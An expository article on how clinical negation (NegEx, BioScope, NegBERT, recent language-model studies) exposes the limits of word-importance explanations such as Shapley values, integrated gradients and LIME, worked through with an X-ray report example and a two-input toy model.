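# Negation and Scope as a Test of Word-Importance Explanations

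## Negation, scope and word-importance scores

Word-importance explanations are a common way to explain a language model's decisions about a text. A program called an attribution method scores each word of the input by its effect on the decision, and a display shows the scores as colours so that readers can quickly see which words mattered. Negation is awkward for this kind of explanation because a word like "no" means little alone, yet it can reverse the meaning of the words after it. Medical records are full of such words, and researchers who build software to read those records have spent decades working out what each "no" applies to.

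An invented line from a chest X-ray report reads, "No evidence of pneumonia, but effusion persists; history of asthma." It mentions three *findings*, which are symptoms, signs or diseases whose status is in question. The pneumonia is absent, the effusion (fluid around the lungs) is present, and the asthma is in the patient's past. Absent, present and past are examples of *assertion statuses*. A text can also describe a finding as possible, hypothetical, or true of someone else, such as the patient's mother.

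Words that signal negation, doubt or time are called *cues*. The cues here are "No" and "history of"; other reports use "denies" or "possible". Each cue has a *scope*, the stretch of the sentence that it affects. The scope of "No" covers "evidence of pneumonia" and ends at "but", so the effusion is not negated. The boundary is often harder to see. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001), which introduced a negation finder called NegEx, gives the example "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia." The "no" applies to the infiltrates (shadows on the lung) but not to the tachycardia (fast heartbeat), and only the word "and" marks the boundary. Sometimes there is no separate cue. "Afebrile" means "without fever", and *Negation's Not Solved* (Wu, Miller and colleagues, 2014)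 found that one of the four annotated collections it compared treats the word as an absent finding, while the other three do not.

Swapping two words gives "No evidence of effusion, but pneumonia persists; history of asthma." This report describes a different patient with the same ten words, so a program that only counted words would treat the two reports as identical. Philosophers of language call this kind of meaning compositional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the traditional view that the structure of an expression and the meanings of its parts together determine what the whole means.

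### What a word score measures

An attribution method explains one output of a model for a given text. Suppose a model reads the X-ray line and returns a probability that the patient now has pneumonia. The method gives each word a number, called its *word score*. A word with a positive score raised the probability, a word with a negative score lowered it, and a word with a score near zero made little difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, prints positive words in red, negative words in blue and neutral words in grey. In the X-ray line, one might hope to see "No" in blue.

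Every score is relative to a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for the absence of the words. The baseline could be an empty text or the same text with words masked. For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which all the numbers that encode the words inside the model are zero, and they concede that no real text corresponds to it.

The choice of baseline can determine the result. If the baseline is the X-ray line with only "No" removed, "No" is the only difference between the two texts and gets all the credit for the low probability. If only "pneumonia" is blanked out instead, "No" appears in both texts and most methods will give it no credit. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) summarize the baseline as the question "Compared to what?" They conclude that no attribution method avoids such assumptions, and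 that a heat-map published without stating them is hard to interpret.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Word-importance scores can look right and still misrepresent how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if it convinces a human reader. A picture of the X-ray line with "No" in deep blue would convince a doctor, because that is how a doctor reads the line. But if the model ignored "No" and gave a low probability because of the word "asthma", the picture would be plausible and unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

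The opposite combination can be useful. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the word "charles" pushed the model towards "yes/no question". Nobody reasons like that, so the score exposed a flaw in what the model had learned.

People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by studying its colours. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help users do better work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and their results would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

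That leaves indirect tests, such as erasing the words with the highest scores and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results vary with the task and the model. For that reason, a recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still treats how to measure faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already doubted that any method would ever be strictly faithful, and asked for ways to say when one is faithful enough for a given use.

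### Three faults that look alike

Suppose a display of the X-ray line shows "pneumonia" in strong red and "No" in pale grey. There are three possible explanations. The model may have mishandled the negation, as the display suggests; the method may have misrepresented a model that handled it properly; or one number per word may be unable to represent the effect of "No". Each problem needs a different fix, and the following sections treat them separately.

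The model's output is the first thing to check, before any of the colours. If the model puts the probability of pneumonia at 90% both with and without the words "No evidence of", then the explanation is faithful when it colours "No" grey, and the fault lies in the model's failure to handle negation.

This does happen with recent models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them pairs of questions that were identical except for an added "not", "never" or similar word. One question was "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which almost any city except Madrid is a correct answer. When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna about 52%. In the six open-source models, the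 mistake was more common when the model was more confident of its original answer. One would hope for the opposite, since knowing that the capital is Madrid ought to make it easier to avoid that answer.

These questions are unusual, and someone reading a report that says "no pneumonia" doesn't have to name another disease instead, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to hospital records. *NAST* (2026) provides some clinical evidence of the same weakness. It tested seven medical vision-language models, which match scans with written descriptions, and all seven did worse when the description used a negation than when it expressed the same clinical meaning in positive words.

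In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Chat to remove negated statements, and speculation unrelated to any abnormal finding, from radiology reports. Given ten worked examples, it reached an F1 score of 0.974 on the reports' key terms (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect). Smaller models trained on thousands of labelled reports reached 0.982 to 0.985. So a model can be very good at finding negations when that is its task, but whether it uses them when deciding something else has to be checked for each model.

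Now suppose the model's probability of pneumonia is 3% with "No evidence of" in place and 90% without it. The model depends heavily on the phrase, so a method that scores every word of it near zero misrepresents the model. One well-understood cause is that some methods score a word by its gradient, which is how much the output would change if the word's encoding changed very slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows and then levels off. Once the output is level, a small change in the input has no effect, so the gradient and the score are both zero, even though the input caused the whole rise. Similarly, a model that is already certain pneumonia is absent may not react to a slightly weaker "No".

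Different methods can also give different scores for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that both ranked the inputs in the same order of importance). Two explanations can differ without either being mistaken, since the methods may measure different things. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes this point about two methods applied to a picture of a handwritten zero. Removing one pixel at a time shows the effect of each pixel alone, whereas integrated gradients better captures the combined effect of many pixels.

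When an explanation of a real model looks wrong, it is often hard to tell whether the method or the model is at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues report that none of the experimental tests they could think of separated these two causes from each other or from a third, that an input with pieces removed may be unlike the training data. They therefore based their design on properties that any sensible method should have, rather than on such tests.

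The last possibility is that the model and the method both work correctly, but the format of the explanation misleads. The model outputs a 3% probability of pneumonia, and the method computes exactly what its definition specifies. However, "pneumonia" raises the probability sharply in a text without "No", but not when it follows "No". A single score can only represent one of these effects or something in between. If the word is coloured red as a result, a reader sees a disease highlighted in the report of a patient who doesn't have it. "No" has a matching problem, because it carries no information about pneumonia by itself and affects the output here only in combination with another word.

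A more serious problem is that the scores don't show what "No" applies to. Imagine one model that treats any "No" in a report as a mild sign of health, wherever it stands, and another that works out its scope. Both might return 3% on the X-ray line, with the same score for every word. On the swapped line, where the pneumonia persists, the second model would flag the pneumonia, but the first would return 3% again because the words are the same. The scores for the original line don't reveal this difference, because it lies in a relation between two words and the format only scores each word separately.

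Researchers who study these methods already know this. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independent contribution of each part of an input as one of the assumptions behind heat-maps, but decline to endorse it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves that, for the methods it compares, the scores match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only when the model behaves linearly, meaning that each input has a fixed effect regardless of the other inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues end their paper by saying that they have not addressed interactions between inputs.

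### Why clinical records make a good test

Doctors write down what they did not find because it can be evidence against one of the many diseases that cause, say, a cough. In a second paper, *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports*, Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) ran a negation finder over 42,160 reports that physicians at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center had dictated in July 2000. It marked between 39% and 83% of clinical observations as absent, depending on the type of report. For specific conditions, the share was 98% for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), 76% for pleural effusion and 75% for pneumonia, so treating every mention of pneumonia as a case would have been wrong about three times in four.

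A program did the marking, but physicians checked a sample of 400 sentences and upheld 97% of its decisions. The figure for "not" was only 63%, because the word often applies to something other than the disease. For example, "This is not the source of the infection" does not deny that there is an infection.

Other counts are much lower. Wu and colleagues report shares of 4% to 21% across their four collections, two of which also count things like body parts and drugs, which writers seldom negate. In *The BioScope corpus*, Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) found a negation in 13.55% of the sentences in a set of radiology reports. The share depends on what one counts and where. Even so, one of Wu and colleagues' collections has more than 6,000 hand-labelled negated findings, which is plenty to test an explanation on.

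The labels are also unusually reliable. When pairs of physicians judged the same 200 sentences for the original NegEx paper, they disagreed on only one term. Whether a report denies pneumonia is rarely a matter of opinion, so a tester can establish whether the model is right before looking at any word score, but the labels don't show how the model reached its answer.

Misreading a "no" can cause a healthy patient to be recorded as sick. Vincze and colleagues mention that a hospital which codes a negated diagnosis as a real one may face a financial penalty. At Chi Mei Hospital in Taiwan, the information system displays important words in radiology reports, such as "nodule", in a different colour. It uses keywords rather than an attribution method, but its readers are in much the same position as readers of coloured word scores. Weng, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Deep Learning Approach for Negation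 and Speculation Detection*, examined 6,000 of the hospital's reports and found that 39% of the important diagnostic keywords were in statements that denied the finding or speculated about it without any underlying abnormality. They worry about false alarms. In a survey they cite, only 55.7% of clinicians read the entire report thoroughly, and some of the others may see little more than the coloured words.

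## How clinical text systems find what is negated

A display that highlights "nodule" in every radiology report needs a second program to identify which mentions are negated. Researchers have been writing such programs since the 1990s. The early ones matched phrases from a list and counted words, later ones analysed grammar, and the newest are large language models. All of them must find the negation cue, which is usually easy, and then determine which findings it applies to, which is often difficult.

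### NegEx

NegEx is the best known of the early programs and one of the simplest. Chapman and colleagues wanted something that a hospital could quickly add to an existing search tool, and they bet that doctors deny findings in few enough ways for a short list of phrases to catch most of them. The program handles each sentence separately, in five steps:

1. A preliminary program strips out the punctuation and marks the findings, using a large catalogue of medical terms. Each finding becomes a single unit, however many words it has. The longest match wins, so the program marks "nonspecific viral rash" rather than "rash".
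2. NegEx sets aside *pseudo-negations*, which are phrases that look like a negation of the finding but are not one. Its list includes "gram negative" (a class of bacteria), "not rule out" and "without difficulty".
3. It searches for cues. Most come before the finding, like "no", "denies" and "no evidence of". A few, like "unlikely", come after it.
4. It measures the distance. A cue applies to a finding if at most five units (words or marked findings) stand between them.
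5. It labels a finding absent if a cue reaches it, and "not absent" otherwise.

One of the original paper's examples is "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema", in which cyanosis (bluish skin) and edema (swelling) match entries in the catalogue. "No" comes directly before "cyanosis", and three units stand between "no" and "edema". NegEx correctly labels both findings absent.

NegEx makes an error on the X-ray line, "No evidence of pneumonia, but effusion persists; history of asthma". It correctly labels the pneumonia absent, but it also labels the effusion absent, because only two units, "pneumonia" and "but", separate "effusion" from "no evidence of". The asthma is one word out of range. Swapping "pneumonia" and "effusion" doesn't change the output, because both are still within range. NegEx therefore produces the same record for two patients with different diseases, as would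 a program that only counted words.

The obvious fix is to end the scope at a word like "but". *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007), an extension of NegEx that also covers past and hypothetical findings, uses such words as termination terms. The phrase lists are also easy to replace. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* describes a Swedish version with the same three types of list: cues before the finding, cues after it, and pseudo-negations.

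For the first evaluation, three physicians labelled 1,235 findings in 1,000 sentences from intensive-care discharge summaries. They judged 343 of the findings absent. NegEx labelled 77.8% of those absent (its sensitivity) and correctly did not label 94.5% of the others absent (its specificity). The specificity is slightly inflated because it counts 164 ambiguous findings as "not absent". When NegEx labelled a finding absent, it was right 84.5% of the time.

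The program it replaced negated everything from the cue to the end of the sentence. That program caught more of the absent findings (88.3%), but only 68.4% of the findings it marked as absent really were. Chapman and colleagues credit the five-word window with most of the improvement. The window also explains part of the loss in sensitivity, because doctors often negate long lists of findings and the window can end before the list does.

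Meystre and Haug (2005), in *Automation of a problem list using natural language processing*, swap these numbers, giving NegEx a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 77.8%. In the original counts, NegEx caught 267 of the 343 absent findings, which is a sensitivity of 77.8%. To reach 94.5%, it would have had to catch all 324 that remain after excluding the 19 in sentences with none of its phrases. The difference matters when choosing a tool, because NegEx misses more than a fifth of negated findings but seldom negates one that it shouldn't.

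Few of the difficulties in detecting negation come from rare cues. In their follow-up study, Chapman and colleagues found that seven phrases produced 90% of the negations, and that "no" alone produced about half. It is harder to determine how a cue affects the words around it. The original paper compares "We did not treat the infection" with "We did not detect an infection". The two sentences have nearly the same grammar, but the first patient has an infection and the second doesn't. Counting words can't distinguish them, because the difference depends on the meanings of "treat" and "detect".

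NegEx cannot detect a negation that has no cue, as when the physicians judged hepatitis absent in a patient who had received a hepatitis vaccine. It also missed many denials of bleeding and seizures because its list of pseudo-negations included "no further". The physicians usually took "no further bleeding" to mean that the bleeding was absent.

### BioScope

The physicians' labels show whether a finding is absent, but not which words the negation cue covers. BioScope, a collection that Vincze and colleagues published in 2008, marks every cue and its scope in three kinds of text, but doesn't mark the findings. It also marks expressions of doubt, which a later section covers. Two linguists annotated the texts independently, and a third, who had written the guidelines, settled their disagreements.

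| Part of BioScope | Documents | Sentences | Negation cues | Agreement on cues | Agreement on full scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 1,954 | 6,383 | 877 | 90.7% | 76.3% |
| Full biology papers | 9 | 2,670 | 389 | 79.4% | 70.9% |
| Abstracts of biology papers | 1,273 | 11,871 | 1,848 | 91.5% | 92.5% |

The agreement figures are F1 scores that compare one linguist's marks with the other's. Two full scopes agree only if they start and end at the same words.

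The guidelines ask for the shortest possible cue and the longest possible scope, with the cue counted as part of the scope. How far the scope extends depends on the grammar:

- After a verb or an auxiliary verb, it usually runs to the end of the clause.
- After a preposition, it covers the phrase that follows. In a line about a kidney "without hydronephrosis" (swelling from trapped urine), the scope is just those two words.
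- If "no" or "neither" belongs to the subject of the sentence, the scope is the whole sentence.
- If the verb is passive, the scope also takes in the subject before it, since that would be the object of the same verb in the active voice.
- If the text doesn't mention what the cue negates, as in "Negative chest radiograph", the scope is the cue alone.

Punctuation and conjunctions generally mark the boundary of a negation's scope, so the scope in the X-ray line would stop before "but". A negative word doesn't always count as a cue. For example, the linguists left "not always" unmarked because it means "sometimes".

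Some sentences have two readings. "There is no primary impairment of glucocorticoid metabolism in the asthmatics" could mean that the metabolism is unimpaired, or that it is impaired for some secondary reason. Vincze and colleagues chose the wider scope in such cases, which here runs to the end of the sentence and includes "the asthmatics". Those people do have asthma, so a program that treated every disease inside a scope as absent would be wrong about them. A scope therefore limits which findings a cue could negate, without determining which ones it does.

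The agreement figures support the same conclusion. In the radiology reports, the two linguists marked identical scopes only about three-quarters of the time. Vincze and colleagues think much of this disagreement arose because one linguist had little experience of analysing texts. That linguist's scopes matched the final version 79% of the time, compared with 95% for the more experienced one. Even so, the NegEx physicians hardly ever disagreed. People seem to agree much more readily about which findings a report denies than about where a scope begins and ends. Labels for denied findings are therefore the safer standard for testing explanations. A test that requires the exact scope partly tests whether the explanation follows BioScope's conventions.

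### From word counts to trained models

The first big change after NegEx was to measure distance through a sentence's grammar instead of by counting words. A program called a dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on, and the links form paths. Wu and colleagues give the example "no evidence of coughing, rales, or wheezing" (rales are crackling sounds in the lungs). "No" isn't among the five words before "wheezing", but a short path through the grammar connects them. The DepNeg system uses rules about such paths. In the X-ray line, a correct parse would connect "No" to "pneumonia" through "evidence", while "effusion" belongs to the separate clause around "persists". DepNeg would then avoid NegEx's mistake of marking the effusion as negated.

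On notes from the Mayo Clinic, DepNeg was correct for 97% of the findings it labelled negated, and it caught 74% of the negated findings. NegEx's figures were 84% and 78%, but on different notes, so the comparison is rough. Relying on grammar is also a weakness with clinical notes because doctors often don't write in full sentences. According to Weng and colleagues, the early rule-based tools did poorly on unusual grammar and on negations that could be understood only by reading more than one sentence.

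*NegBio* (2017) applied dependency patterns to radiology reports. Another tool first marks the findings, and NegBio checks each one against the patterns. These can detect negation without "no" or "not", as in "Lungs are clear of acute infiltrates or pleural effusion". *Radiology Text Analysis System (RadText)* (2022), which describes a larger system that includes NegBio, shows sample output for "There is no pneumonia or pneumothorax." The entry for "pneumothorax" marks the finding as negated and identifies the pattern that matched, in which a finding is the direct grammatical parent of the word "no".

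People have to write all these patterns by hand, but collections like BioScope made it possible for a program to learn scopes from examples instead. *The Impact of Pretrained Language Models on Negation and Speculation Detection* divides the task into cue detection and scope resolution. A typical trained system first finds the cues, then decides which words fall within the scope of each one. Morante and Daelemans published an early system of this kind in 2009, and others used convolutional networks in 2016. *Scope resolution of predicted negation cues* (2021) cites both systems and uses neural networks for each step. As its title suggests, the second step has to work with predicted cues. If the first step misses a cue, the second cannot find its scope, so scores measured with perfect cues will be higher than those the system achieves in use.

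The next systems started from models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. One such model is BERT, a neural network from Google, which researchers can adapt to a particular task with a modest number of labelled examples, a process called fine-tuning. *NegBERT* (Khandelwal and Sawant, 2019) fine-tuned BERT to find negation cues and scopes. Its F1 scores for scope were 95.7% on BioScope's abstracts and 91.2% on its full papers, with similar scores on Sherlock Holmes stories and on reviews. All four scores were higher than the previous best on the same texts.

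NegBERT's 91.2% can't be compared directly with the linguists' 70.9% agreement on the same papers, so it doesn't show that NegBERT was better than people at this. NegBERT's score counts individual words, so most of a scope that is one word too long still counts as correct, whereas the linguists' figure counts a scope only if both ends match. None of the four collections consists of patient records.

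### How well current language models do

The best recent figures come from the radiology study by Weng and colleagues, in which smaller fine-tuned models narrowly beat GPT-5.3 Chat. GPT-5.3 Chat had an F1 score of 0.974, compared with 0.957 for Gemma 4 and 0.950 for Qwen3.6-Plus, two other large models. The gap between GPT-5.3 Chat and Gemma 4 was wider on the shorthand radiologists sometimes use, such as "(–) Metastasis" or "Dense MCA sign: No". GPT-5.3 Chat caught 97% of the negations in that style and Gemma 4 caught 82%, though both caught at least 97% of those in ordinary sentences.

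The study scored the models on twelve alert words, including "fracture" and "tumor". In "No US evidence of thrombosis at bilateral lower extremities", a model gets full credit for recognising that the thrombosis is negated, whether it ends the scope after "thrombosis" or at the end of the line. This suits a hospital that wants fewer false alarms, and it avoids the disagreements over scope boundaries that affected BioScope. But it means the score of 0.974 isn't comparable with NegBERT's figures. Cost may matter more to a hospital than a small gain in score. One of the fine-tuned models processed 1,200 reports in 57 seconds for about a cent, while GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and cost nearly $22.

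Results vary more on other kinds of notes. *A Large Language Model Based Pipeline for Review of Systems Entity Recognition* (2025) tested open models on the part of a clinical note where the doctor records, for each body system, which symptoms the patient has or denies. All but the smaller Llama 3.1 correctly classified the negation status of more than 90% of the symptoms, and gpt-oss reached 96.5%. These percentages exclude symptoms the models failed to find.

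Results were much worse in a German emergency department. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* (Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fine-tuned BERT model detected negation better than two models that the researchers had not trained for the task. One of the untrained models found only a quarter of the negations, for an F1 score of 0.35. (The article's text attributes the weakest results to Mistral-Nemo, a fairly small language model, but the table's caption names GLiNER.) The test used about 22 notes, 15% of a set of 150, and the hospital's data-protection rules limited the researchers to models that they could run on its own servers. The result is therefore a warning about small models in German, but probably not a good guide to what the largest models can do.

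Detecting a negation is also different from answering a question that depends on one. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on questions about the text of clinical guidelines. It answered 56.3% of them correctly overall, but only 31.6% of those whose correct answer was "no". One guideline said that adding dry needling to physical therapy "provides no added benefit" for chronic neck pain, but the model answered that it provided a benefit.

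### Do high scores carry over?

By 2014, several systems for detecting negation in clinical text had achieved high scores, but their developers had mostly tested each one on the kind of text they had built it for. Wu and colleagues list seven earlier systems, five of which had F1 scores between 93% and 95%. They argued that it is easy to optimise a system for one collection and much harder to make one that works everywhere.

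Wu and colleagues tested this on four collections. SHARP contains radiology and breast-cancer notes from two institutions, and i2b2 contains hospital notes from three, mostly discharge summaries. MiPACQ mixes clinical notes with encyclopedia articles and doctors' questions. The NegEx Test Set consists of sentences from Pittsburgh. Every system received the correct findings in advance and only had to decide which were negated. Wu and colleagues ran an unmodified version of NegEx on all four collections. They also trained a classifier that used the words around a finding, the nearest cue and several kinds of grammatical information, including DepNeg's paths. The table gives the F1 scores, in bold where the training and test texts came from the same collection.

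| System | Tested on SHARP | Tested on i2b2 | Tested on MiPACQ | Tested on NegEx Test Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx, unmodified | 62.3% | 82.1% | 71.3% | 95.3% |
| Classifier trained on SHARP | **93.5%** | 80.7% | 61.2% | 87.3% |
| Classifier trained on i2b2 | 74.7% | **93.6%** | 71.9% | 95.4% |
| Classifier trained on MiPACQ | 72.9% | 82.6% | **73.6%** | 59.3% |
| Classifier trained on NegEx Test Set | 58.6% | 81.1% | 70.6% | – |
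| Classifier trained on the three other collections | 79.0% | 83.9% | 69.1% | 69.9% |

The first two columns strongly support the argument. When its training data came from elsewhere, the classifier lost about 10 to 13 points on i2b2 and between 14 and 35 on SHARP. The SHARP scores are imprecise because the test set has only 48 negated findings, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. NegEx did very well on sentences from the hospital where it was developed, and poorly on SHARP.

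Wu and colleagues found that training on a fifth of the i2b2 data gave about the same scores on the other collections as training on all of it, even though scores on i2b2 itself kept rising with more data. Adding other collections to the training data could even lower scores. Training on i2b2 alone gave 95.4% on the NegEx Test Set, but adding SHARP and MiPACQ reduced this to 69.9%.

The last two columns are harder to fit into the argument. On MiPACQ, training on local data produced only 73.6%, barely more than the unmodified NegEx, so a lack of tuning does not fully explain why that collection is difficult. The classifier trained on i2b2 matched NegEx on NegEx's own Test Set without having seen any of the test sentences. This looks like the generalisation that Wu and colleagues said was missing, though the classifier may have trained on similar writing, since some of the i2b2 notes came from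 the same Pittsburgh medical center as the Test Set.

Some of the losses may come from differences in labelling rather than classifier mistakes. About 8% of the negated findings in i2b2 are single terms with the negation built in, like "afebrile" or "NAD" (no acute distress). A classifier that learns from i2b2 to treat "afebrile" as negated will lose points for the same answer in the other three collections. The collections also differ in how much text makes up a finding. The NegEx Test Set can treat a whole statement like "Right ventricular function is normal" as one finding, while SHARP and MiPACQ mostly mark short phrases. Wu and colleagues couldn't measure how much of the drop came from these differences, because nobody had labelled the same text under two sets of guidelines.

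So "tuning" covers both learning how a hospital's doctors write and learning what its annotators mean by "negated". In all four collections, the most informative signs of negation involve the word "no" close to the finding or grammatically tied to it. Other clues vary between collections. "Denies", for example, is useful in most clinical notes but almost useless in SHARP, where radiologists have no reason to report what a patient told them.

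Newer systems have not solved the problem. *Extracting Post-Acute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Symptoms from Clinical Notes* (2025) fine-tuned three biomedical versions of BERT on i2b2 data and local notes to classify the status of long-COVID symptoms. The model that did best on the study's internal test notes had an average F1 score of 0.82 on those notes and 0.745 on a second set. Wu and colleagues would predict a drop, though the margins of error overlap. The 0.82 is perhaps more telling, since it is well below the mid-90s scores that made the problem look solved.

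Large language models need less tuning, but the best results still involve some. GPT-5.3 Chat reached 0.974 without fine-tuning, but a radiologist had revised its instructions over six rounds, using about 80 reports from the same group of hospitals. Its ten worked examples came from there too. The instructions also spelled out the hospitals' own definition of what to remove, which directly addresses the problem of differing definitions. Weng and colleagues haven't tested the method at an unrelated hospital, and they expect differences in reporting style to affect its performance. Tuning seems to take much less work than it did in 2014, but it is too early to say that it has become unnecessary.

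A model's published score on negation is therefore weak evidence of how it handles negation in a new set of records. Anyone testing explanations has to check the model's answers on those records, using the labels' definition of "negated".

### Cues and findings as pairs

These systems mostly determine whether a particular cue applies to a particular finding. NegEx measures the distance between the two, and DepNeg and NegBio look for a grammatical connection. NegBERT and BioScope work with stretches of text, each tied to a particular cue. Negation is therefore a relation between words rather than a property of any single word. An explanation of how a model read the X-ray line has to show which cue the model connected with which finding.

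NegBio's output already has this form, naming a cue and what it negates. It is also faithful, because the pattern it reports is the reason the program labelled the finding as negated. A large language model can easily produce something that looks similar. Weng and colleagues instructed theirs to list the trigger words and a justification for every passage it removed. Such an account also names a cue and what it negates, but the model could write a convincing one whether or not its decision depended on those words.

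A *minimal pair*, two texts that differ in one element, can test whether a model has connected "No evidence of" with the pneumonia alone. If it has, deleting those words should change its answer about the pneumonia but not its answer about the effusion. If both answers change, the model has probably given the cue too wide a scope, as NegEx did.

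## What one score per word can and cannot represent

A minimal pair tests one change to one text, whereas word scores are supposed to summarise the effect of every word at once. A model with two inputs is enough to begin working out mathematically how much such a summary can represent.

Let p be 1 if a text contains "pneumonia" and 0 if it doesn't, and let n do the same for "no". The toy model is

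f = p(1 − n)

The model outputs 1 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "no pneumonia", "no" and the empty text. It handles negation perfectly, so odd word scores would not be due to a model error. The text to explain is "no pneumonia" and the baseline is the empty text.

### Five methods on the toy model

*Leave-one-out*, also called occlusion, deletes one word and records the difference:

score of word i = f(full text) − f(text without word i)

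Deleting "pneumonia" leaves "no", and the output stays at 0, so "pneumonia" scores 0. Deleting "no" leaves "pneumonia", and the output rises from 0 to 1, so "no" scores −1.

*Gradient times input* doesn't delete anything. It multiplies each input by the slope of the output at that point:

score of input i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The slope with respect to p is 1 − n, or 0 when "no" is present. The slope with respect to n is −p, or −1. The scores are again 0 and −1 because the toy model's output follows a straight line when only one input changes. The two methods would give different scores for a model whose output had levelled off, because the slope there is close to zero.

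*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. The method adds the words to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each word makes. For a text of d words the formula is

score of word i = sum over all S of [s!(d − s − 1)!/d!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where S is any set of the other words and s is the number of words in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. "No pneumonia" has only two orders. If "pneumonia" goes in first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and "no" then brings it back to 0. If "no" goes in first, neither word changes anything. The averages are +1/2 for "pneumonia" and −1/2 for "no".

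Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output on every subset of the words, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 inputs. In practice, programs estimate the values by sampling some of the orders in which words can be added. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post that recommends Shapley values for language models, estimates that each explanation takes a couple of hundred model runs or more.

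*Integrated gradients* moves all the inputs together from the baseline b to the text x and averages the slopes along the way:

score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope taken at b + α(x − b)

Along this path p and n both equal α, so the halfway point is a "text" that half contains each word. The slope is 1 − α for p, which averages 1/2, and −α for n, which averages −1/2. These scores match the Shapley values.

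*LIME* switches words on and off, collects the outputs, and fits the simple formula g = a + bp + cn to them. It chooses the numbers a, b and c that minimise

sum over texts z of w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + a penalty for complexity

where w(z) is the weight of each text. The slopes b and c are the word scores. With equal weights on the four possible texts and no penalty, the best fit is 1/4 + p/2 − n/2. It gives 3/4 for "pneumonia", where the model gives 1, and 1/4 for "no pneumonia", where the model gives 0. In fact it is wrong by exactly 1/4 on all four texts.

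| Method | Score of "pneumonia" | Score of "no" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley values | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures a word's effect in the finished text, where "pneumonia" makes no difference because "no" is already there. Shapley values also count the effect of adding "pneumonia" before "no" is present, which raises the output by one point. Integrated gradients does something similar with fractions of words. LIME describes the model's average behaviour over a set of texts, so its scores depend on the set. Normally it gives more weight to texts that resemble the original. If the empty text gets no weight, the formula fits the other three texts perfectly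 and the scores become 0 and −1, the same as for leave-one-out.

Changing the baseline changes the scores, as with the X-ray line. With "pneumonia" as the baseline instead of the empty text, both Shapley values and integrated gradients give "pneumonia" a score of 0 and "no" a score of −1. With "no" as the baseline, both words score 0.

### Completeness

The last column of the table concerns a property called *completeness*. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the model's output on the text minus its output on the baseline:

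sum of all scores = f(text) − f(baseline)

Shapley values are complete because the changes in output from adding words one at a time, in any order, add up to the whole difference between the baseline and the full text. Integrated gradients is complete because adding up slopes along a path gives the total change along it, provided the model is smooth enough. Leave-one-out and gradient times input are not complete, as the table shows. LIME's scores add up correctly here, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

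When a model handles "no pneumonia" correctly, its output is about the same as if the report had never mentioned pneumonia. Completeness then requires the scores to add up to about zero, so any blue on "no" needs an equal amount of red elsewhere, which in the toy model falls on "pneumonia".

A single word's positive and negative effects can also cancel in its score. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) applied integrated gradients to a neural network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. The scores were the same when both inputs were on as when both were off. Double negatives have this structure. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a report denies pain, and it reads one negation cue as a denial but two cues, as in "not without pain", as no denial. Starting from "pain" alone, each cue raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if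 it is added second. Shapley values average over both orders, so each cue scores 0. Both words would therefore appear unimportant, although deleting either one would change the model's output from 0 to 1.

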